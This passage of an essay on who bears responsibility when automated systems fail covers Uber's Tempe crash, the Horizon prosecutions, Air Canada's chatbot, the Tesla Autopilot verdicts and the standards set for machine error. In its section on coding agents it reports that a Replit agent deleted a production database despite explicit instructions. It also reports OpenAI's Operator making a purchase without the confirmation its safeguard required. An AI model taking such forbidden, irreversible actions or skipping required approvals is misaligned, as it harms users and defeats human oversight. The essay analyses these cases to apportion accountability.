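Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way to see the fault and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity.

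The idea is useful, but it could excuse almost anyone who works with a machine. Applying it fairly requires asking how much the person could really have done, and whether others who could have prevented the harm escaped blame.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

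| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected Herzberg, but the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car left a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg ahead |
| 2.0 | The last moment at which full braking could have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision but held off braking for one second |
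| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect this. The one-second delay was meant to prevent sudden braking for false alarms and give the driver time to act. After that second, emergency braking could only make the crash less severe, not prevent it, so the design ruled it out.

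The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which might have prevented the crash, but Uber had disabled it because its radar and the radar of Uber's self-driving system could interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Uber had cameras pointed at the drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them.

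Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB found that her personal phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip and was in the centre console, where she had been looking. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said that the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone. If her lawyers were right, she was still not watching the road, but the distraction came from her job.

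The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but a reader could easily take "probable cause" to mean "culprit". Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, objects that the board singled out Vasquez despite its own findings about Uber. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, puts more weight on the company's role, calling the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that did not put safety first.

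The legal consequences were less evenly divided. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks on undisclosed terms, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*. A year after the crash, county attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that an accident had been bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car, and the prosecutor replied that she'd had only one job.

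Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone describes the outcome of Vasquez's case better than it describes her conduct. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although several people's decisions had removed safeguards. But an attentive driver could probably have stopped the car, so she was not a helpless operator facing misleading instruments. Still, her inattention was the kind of failure that Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier and that Uber had already seen in other drivers. This doesn't excuse her, but it makes Uber more answerable for relying on one unsupervised person.

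Uber did face consequences. Arizona suspended its testing, and the company stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car again, monitored their attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and kept to 25 miles per hour. It could have taken most of these precautions before the crash.

### A coding agent that deleted a database

Rabanser and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a production database (the live data a business runs on) despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. At least three parties could have been answerable: the user, Replit, and the developer of the agent's language model.

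The user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent what he wanted to protect. A language model will probably follow such an instruction, but the instruction can't prevent it from doing otherwise. Lemkin could not step in after the agent had issued the command, and it would be unreasonable to expect him to watch every command when the product's appeal was that he didn't have to. He would have been more answerable if Replit had offered him a technical block on such commands and he had switched it off to save time.

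Replit was in the best position to prevent the deletion. It chose the model, connected it to the database and decided which actions needed a person's approval. It needed only to expect that an agent able to delete live data would sometimes do so, not to predict this particular error. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised, said that such a deletion should never be possible, and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. This is roughly what Kiener thinks an answerable party owes. The planned separation also suggests that there was no real responsibility gap, because Replit could have taken this simple precaution earlier.

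The model's developer could train the model to obey prohibitions more reliably, and should be able to tell customers how often the model disobeys them. But the developer did not control Replit's permissions and could not have stopped this deletion. It would be more responsible if it had promised that the model always obeys such instructions, or had known of a dangerous weakness and not disclosed it.

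The question of who is answerable is simpler for OpenAI's Operator agent, because one company made both the model and the product. When a newspaper columnist asked it to find cheap eggs, it bought some for $31.43 without the confirmation that OpenAI's own safeguard required from him. Confirmation is a form of supervision that works only if the agent stops to ask. Companies can instead put the limit outside the model, for example by withholding the card number or the permission to delete. Volvo's emergency brakes were a safeguard of this kind, because they did not depend on Uber's software recognising Herzberg.

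### Who can stop the machine?

In autumn 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how much control people should hand to AI. Axios reported on November 25 that some employees of Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

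Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction matters politically because voters can remove a government but may be unable to remove a system that everything depends on. It is less useful for deciding who is answerable for harm. In Tempe, the system had a single task, driving, and people still disagreed about how to divide the blame between Vasquez and Uber. A society could also hand over a great deal of power one task at a time, without anyone deciding that a machine should govern.

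Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a more practical proposal in October, The Next Web reported. He argued that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. This would help when a task takes hours and someone is watching, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will intervene in time. Vasquez was authorised to stop the car throughout the trip, and an agent can delete a database before anyone reads the command.

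The comparison with insiders also has a limit. A company can question an employee who misuses her access, dismiss her or report her to the police, so she bears some of the consequences. The company can withdraw a model's access too, but the model has no job or liberty to lose, so the people who granted the access remain answerable for what it did.

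## What happens when a system promised to be reliable fails?

A company that sells a machine has usually promised something about how well it works. Suppose a baker buys scales that the maker guarantees are accurate to the nearest gram, so she stops weighing her flour twice. If the scales are wrong, the maker may owe her for the spoiled bread. But if a customer complains that his loaf is too light, she can point to the scales and leave him to prove that they are faulty. He will find that hard, because the scales are in her kitchen.

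Hundreds of people who ran British post offices were once in much the same position as this customer, but they also risked going to prison.

### The presumption that computers work

From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office expected them to repay any cash that Horizon showed as missing and prosecuted many of them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly used Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. There had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years.

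English law once offered some protection against this. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected its output, according to a speaker in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The section's repeal took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

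Courts then fell back on an older presumption about mechanical instruments, a category that includes computers. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) gives the classic wording: without evidence to the contrary, courts will presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time".

In principle the prosecution still had to prove guilt. But in a Horizon case much of the proof was a figure the system had calculated, and the court presumed the system had been working. A sub-postmaster could defeat the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might contain it. If she could not get them, the court would probably accept that the money was missing, and she was the obvious suspect. The speaker in the Lords said the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases.

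It also invites a mistake about probability. Computers may nearly always work, but nobody goes to court over accounts that balance. Suppose 10,000 branches submit accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 5,000. It is then right 99.98% of the time, but it still creates

10,000 × 12 ÷ 5,000 = 24

false shortfalls a year. If there are also eight real thefts a year, roughly the old rate of convictions, three-quarters of the shortfalls are the software's doing. The error rate is invented, but the problem arises for any system whose errors look like a rare crime.

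The rise in convictions was itself a reason to look more closely at Horizon, although the new system might have been catching thieves whom the old accounts had missed. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts (a judgment discussed in Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*). Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. Green stresses that the harshness of the law does not make the Post Office's managers and lawyers, or those at Fujitsu, any less culpable.

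Civil courts could be just as hard on sub-postmasters. In 2007 the High Court found that Horizon had been working properly at Lee Castleton's branch in Bridlington and held him liable for a shortfall of about £25,000. He also had to pay £321,000 towards the Post Office's legal costs, which bankrupted him.

The British government has described the presumption in two different ways. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) defines it as a presumption that the computer was operating correctly. The ministry's press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, adds that any evidence the software generates is presumed accurate. In Turing's terms, the narrower version presumes only that there were no errors of functioning, while the broader one also presumes that there were no errors of conclusion. A language model can work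 correctly and still invent a birthday, so a court should not infer that its output is accurate just because it was working. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, gives the arrival of AI and deepfakes in criminal justice as a further reason for reform.

Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025. In February 2026 JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would set conditions for admitting computer evidence, and a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. By March 10 the Lords were discussing a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, objected that this "leaves in place the absurdity" of presuming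 computer evidence reliable, according to Parallel Parliament. He also asked for a change to the rules for civil cases, which would matter to someone in Castleton's position. The presumption was still in force at the time.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. Another page on the website ruled this out, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", Business Law Today reports, but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the correct page.

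Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. According to Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false or misleading information, that he reasonably relied on that information, and that he lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to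 check one part of a website against another. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages.

The airline's argument would probably have failed even if a person had given the advice, since employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. An American appeals court took a similar view of computers as early as 1972. It wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault", and held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that the company's computer had issued.

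Moffatt's victory offers users of modern AI less protection than it might seem. Sookman notes that the chatbot reportedly wasn't built with AI. If its answers were written in advance, someone could have checked each one before customers saw it, which is impossible with a language model that composes new answers. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman thinks a company might defend itself by describing how it trained and tested its chatbot. If a carefully tested model still gets one answer in a thousand wrong, the company may not have been negligent, and the customer could be left with the loss.

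Sookman ends his post by disclosing that he wrote it with help from Microsoft's Copilot and joking that any "mistakes are CoPilot's". Air Canada had seriously made much the same argument.

### Tesla's Autopilot

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) provides most of the facts of the Benavides case. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver was supposed to keep watching the road. McGee pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles per hour, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV, and the crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.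 The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or use its emergency brakes.

In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled a separate lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025).

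Tesla's public claims about Autopilot were very different from the warnings in its owner's manual.

| Public claim | Warning in the manual |
|---|---|
| A commercial described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons" | The driver must keep both attention and hands on the task at all times |
| In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the radar would detect any dense object and probably stop the car completely if Autosteer was on | Automatic braking is designed to make a collision less severe, not to avoid it |
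| Two days before the crash, Musk suggested that monitoring drivers helps little once a system is much more reliable than a human | Always watch the road and be ready to act |

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the plaintiffs' claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders and had not relied on anything Tesla told its customers. But the judge let the jury consider whether the car was defective and whether Tesla had warned McGee properly, and Tesla's statements also supported the case for punitive damages.

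By his own account, McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it, but he also believed it would stop for a parked car. Bloom thought a juror might see McGee as a captain who expected his copilot to step in. There was no evidence that he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, though he had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. One of the plaintiffs' experts admitted that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. In a Tesla-commissioned survey of German drivers, 47 of 675 (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

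The link between Tesla's advertising and this crash therefore seems fairly weak to me. The evidence about the design is stronger. The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and similar roads, but the car let McGee use it on a country road. In the three months he had owned the car, the system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park, then putting it back in drive and carrying on with Autopilot. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to suitable conditions and monitor drivers better, but Tesla did not respond.

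Tesla's warnings did not settle the matter either. The messages on the car's screen told McGee to pay attention but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom considered them instructions rather than warnings. The manual mentioned death, but McGee had not read it, and the plaintiffs' expert testified that its electronic format made the warnings hard to reach. The jury had to decide whether this was Tesla's fault.

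Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July.

Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that nobody needs a warning that distracted driving is dangerous. They fear that if adding one safety feature makes a company liable for leaving out others, companies will add fewer. This worry is reasonable for automatic brakes, which can cause accidents by stopping for hazards that aren't there, but less convincing for a rule that Tesla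 had already printed in its own manual. Bloom also found evidence that other manufacturers could avoid the alleged dangers and that Tesla could have fixed them.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

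Electrek also reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for deliberate violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. As with Horizon, the party that said its system was not to blame also controlled much of the evidence.

### Notices that AI can make mistakes

Chatbot companies combine promises and warnings in a similar way. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. ChatGPT displayed a warning under its text box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users not to treat the output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice, and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Microsoft described its consumer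 Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" in its October 2025 terms.

Such terms have legal limits. They are part of a contract with the user, so they cannot normally remove the rights of a bystander who never agreed to them. In Britain a business cannot use them to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. They are more likely to matter when the harm is purely financial. Air Canada apparently did not rely on such terms. A clear notice beside the chatbot might have made it less reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the answer, though the tribunal's remarks about double-checking suggest that it would not have been easily persuaded.

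A general notice is also unlikely to make users much more careful, because it appears beside both right and wrong answers. Participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues followed a lot of bad advice despite a similar warning.

A user can still reasonably check answers when a lot is at stake. If there is a 2% chance that an answer about a $650 refund is wrong, checking it is worth about $13 to the customer, which may well justify five minutes of reading. But if 10,000 customers ask the same question, checking the answer will take them more than 800 hours in total, while the airline could correct it once. It makes more sense for the airline to take responsibility for its fare rules than to tell every customer to check them. For a question that only one user will ever ask, such as whether a chatbot has summarised her notes correctly, she may be the only person who can check.

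Even pointing users to a specific source may not stop them from relying on a wrong answer. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct rules, and Moffatt still relied on what the chatbot said. A notice may therefore do more to shift blame for an error onto the user than to prevent the error. That shift would be a small, contractual version of Elish's moral crumple zone.

### Who pays, and what victims must prove

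Laws differ over who pays for such failures, and how much a victim has to find out about the machine before she can claim.

| Law | Who pays | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, authorised self-driving cars | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the maker | The car was driving itself and caused the accident |
| The EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Usually the maker, including a software maker | The product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume either |
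| Florida, as applied in Benavides | The maker and the driver, each for their share of fault | A defective design or inadequate warning caused the harm |
| British Columbia, as applied in Moffatt | The company that used the chatbot | The company carelessly gave false information, and the victim reasonably relied on it and lost money |

Two Acts govern self-driving cars in Britain. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays first, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to find a fault in the software. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with safety regulation and criminal responsibility. The "user-in-charge", the person in the driving seat of an authorised car, will not be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. She must still take over when the car issues a valid request, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The company behind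 the self-driving system is accountable to the regulator for how the car drives itself. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

The 2024 Act would not have protected McGee, because a system that needs constant supervision does not count as self-driving. But the Act's marketing rules make it an offence to advertise a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself. Prosecutors will be able to act before anyone relies on the advertisement and gets hurt.

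The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker is liable for a defect even if it was not careless, and its terms of use cannot remove that liability. According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt the directive, which covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

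The directive reverses the Horizon presumption in some cases. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm. When the technology is so complex that a claimant would have excessive difficulty proving her case, she may only need to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption, and is better placed to do so because it has the technical records.

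Under these rules, a bystander in Angulo's position could claim all his compensation from the maker of a defective car, even if another person contributed to the accident. The maker could then try to recover some of it from the driver. In Florida, Tesla owed only its third of the compensation. But European courts would be unlikely to add punitive damages close to $200 million.

The directive would not have helped Moffatt or the sub-postmasters, because it covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. It also doesn't usually apply to organisations that only use an AI system, such as banks or hospitals, unless they have substantially modified it. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap by letting courts presume, when a company had carelessly broken certain duties, that its carelessness caused the AI's harmful output.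 The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by an organisation's careless use of AI therefore still depend on each country's own rules about fault.

In the United States, the outcome often depends on the state, and many cases end without a verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. According to IT之家's news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. That claim may have got further than the one in Benavides partly because the plaintiffs were connected to the driver, who could have relied on Tesla's promises. The settlement is confidential,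 so other drivers will learn little from it.

Records from the car can also help the maker. In June 2026 a Texas family sued Tesla and the driver after a Model 3 crashed into their home and killed a 76-year-old woman (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). If the law had presumed that the machine was at fault, or that it was not, nobody would have had to check what happened.

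Buyers who have lost only money face a different difficulty, since few people would sue a carmaker over $8,000 on their own. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, describes a plaintiff who allegedly paid that much extra because Tesla had promised that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving and would soon be able to cross the country by themselves. Tesla objects to the buyers suing as a group, arguing that there is no proof they all saw the disputed claim on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. In October 2026 the drivers asked the full Ninth Circuit to let them continue as a group.

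In December 2025, California's motor vehicle regulator ruled that the term "Autopilot" was misleading and gave Tesla 60 days to act. The regulator did not need to find a buyer who had been misled. By February 2026, nearly seven years after the crash in Key Largo, Tesla had stopped using the term in its Californian marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

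## Should machines be held to a stricter standard than people?

Courts mostly deal with machines that have already hurt someone, but a hospital or a regulator has to decide how good a machine must be before anyone uses it. It can demand a lower error rate from machines than from people. It can also give the company behind the machine extra duties to test it, disclose the results, monitor it in use and compensate the people it harms. Requiring a lower error rate can keep a machine out of use even if it does the job better than people. Extra duties take time and money, but a company with a good machine can usually meet them.

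### Acceptable error rates in medicine

A hospital in Copenhagen started using an AI program to look for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, and it got the first patient wrong. The team were surprised by how sceptical this made them. They then asked the radiology department's staff what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on such X-rays (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*). On average, the 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of human reports but only 6.8% of AI reports.

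In earlier research, human readers made errors on 10% to 14% of knee X-rays, and this program did on 13%. The staff's limit for humans was therefore close to the actual human error rate. Their limit for AI would have ruled out both the program and the human readers.

The poll was informal, and everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answers about AI. The researchers also left out one person who would have accepted errors in 30% of human reports and 80% of AI reports. Including that person would narrow the gap, raising the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. The poll did not test why respondents tolerated more errors from humans, but Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff know and like their human colleagues and expect them to learn, whereas most approved medical AI is a fixed version that cannot learn from its mistakes.

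Most of the other clinicians questioned in *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* also wanted AI to outperform the average specialist. 64% wanted this for disease screening, and 80% wanted it when AI helps a specialist make a diagnosis. The demand for better diagnostic help may have little to do with a double standard, since specialists gain less from advice that is no better than their own judgment.

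Patients' answers seem to depend on the question. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much readier to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they saw making mistakes as human. Most expected healthcare technology to make no mistakes. But in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of making treatment decisions, and they cared far more about the error rate and whether the result was checked than about whether a human or an AI decided. They hardly minded whether the checker was human. Perhaps people state a double standard when asked about AI directly, but mostly choose accuracy when they have to make trade-offs.

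### How safe people want driverless cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China to rate risks from either ordinary cars or self-driving cars, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. They then compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group would accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea. The table shows how many times as safe as ordinary cars people wanted self-driving cars to be.

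| Type of harm | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

People also set very strict limits for human drivers. Half of the South Koreans surveyed would accept no more than about one death a year per 100,000 people from ordinary cars, but the actual rate was 8.5. Taken literally, their answers mean that the roads they use every day are unacceptably dangerous. Such answers are better evidence of a gap between the two standards than of where a regulator should set either one.

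In follow-up studies, students imagined a taxi with the average safety of human drivers. If the taxi drove itself, they trusted it less and felt more afraid. Lower trust helped explain why they found the risk less acceptable and, along with fear, why they were less willing to ride. When the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, another group of students were about as willing to ride in it as in the human's taxi, but they were still more afraid.

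*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver, partly because people overrate their own driving. In the second, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, and people who rated themselves higher also wanted the car to be safer.

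In the third study, the researchers told half of the participants that people tend to overrate their own driving. Those participants rated themselves lower and demanded less of human drivers, but did not detectably lower their demands on self-driving cars. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%, a gap that overconfidence cannot fully explain.

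Shariff and colleagues also point to betrayal aversion, here a particular dislike of being harmed by products meant to protect us. They cite a 2003 study in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If the harms are equally bad, those people accepted almost twice the risk to avoid a small chance of being harmed by the vaccine. Companies that sell driverless cars mainly on safety may therefore make each crash seem worse.

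Some of the demand for extra safety is reasonable, however, because the average crash rate includes drunk and distracted driving. Suppose such driving makes up 10% of all driving and causes 40% of crashes. The other 90% then causes 60% of crashes, so its crash rate is 0.60 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 67% of the average. A self-driving car that is 10% safer than average has a crash rate of 90% of the average, so it would crash about a third more often than careful drivers do. A careful driver would be right to refuse it on safety grounds alone.

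### The case for a single standard

A broken leg hurts as much whether a person or a computer was driving, so if a machine causes fewer injuries than the people it replaces, refusing to use it means more people get hurt. GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting more than 36,000 road deaths a year. It wants the standard to be "progress, not perfection".

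As an illustration, take a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. If cars that are 10% safer than human drivers did all the driving, they would save

40,000 × 0.10 = 4,000 lives a year.

If imperfect self-driving cars did all the driving, they would save about 4,000 lives a year, so waiting ten years for perfect ones would mean about 40,000 more deaths. The saving would be much smaller at first, though, because people replace their cars gradually. If the new cars did 5% of the driving, they would save about 200 lives a year, and they could even increase deaths if only careful drivers switched.

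*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy institute, describes a more detailed model. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save only 580,000 lives. In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, early introduction saved more lives in the long run.

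The model assumes that the cars improve faster when they drive more. If engineers could learn as much from simulations or from tests with safety drivers, waiting would do less harm. Kalra's husband had co-founded a driverless vehicle company, though RAND says this did not influence the work.

Kalra thought the right safety threshold was probably somewhere between just beating the average driver and being nearly perfect. If regulators allowed the cars as soon as they beat the average driver, a single crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry. Liu and colleagues have the same worry, because cars that are only 10% safer would still kill many people. The risk of backlash is a practical reason to set a stricter limit on machine errors, even for a regulator who thinks the public's double standard is unfair.

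A single standard can also favour a machine that is slightly worse than an expert. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, but its radiologists have time to read only 600. At a 12% error rate, they misread 72, and the other 400 patients get no result. If a program with a 13% error rate reads those 400, it adds 52 errors but gives 348 more patients a correct result. Lenskjold and colleagues likewise conclude that AI does not necessarily need a lower error rate than people if it helps short-staffed departments.

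### How safe driverless cars are now

When Kalra and Groves wrote, nobody could say whether driverless cars were safer than human drivers. There is now a good deal of evidence about Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crash rates with those of all human drivers in the areas where it operates, adjusting the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. By Waymo's count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

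| Crashes in which someone was hurt | Expected with average human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| No other vehicle or person involved | 72 | 2 |

These figures include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault. The improvement was smallest in rear-end crashes, perhaps because a driverless car can do less to stop another driver from running into it.

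The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own study of crashes from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. This excluded hundreds of minor collisions that human drivers rarely report. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

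Newer cars have better safety features, so some of Waymo's safety advantage might come from the vehicle rather than the driving system. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

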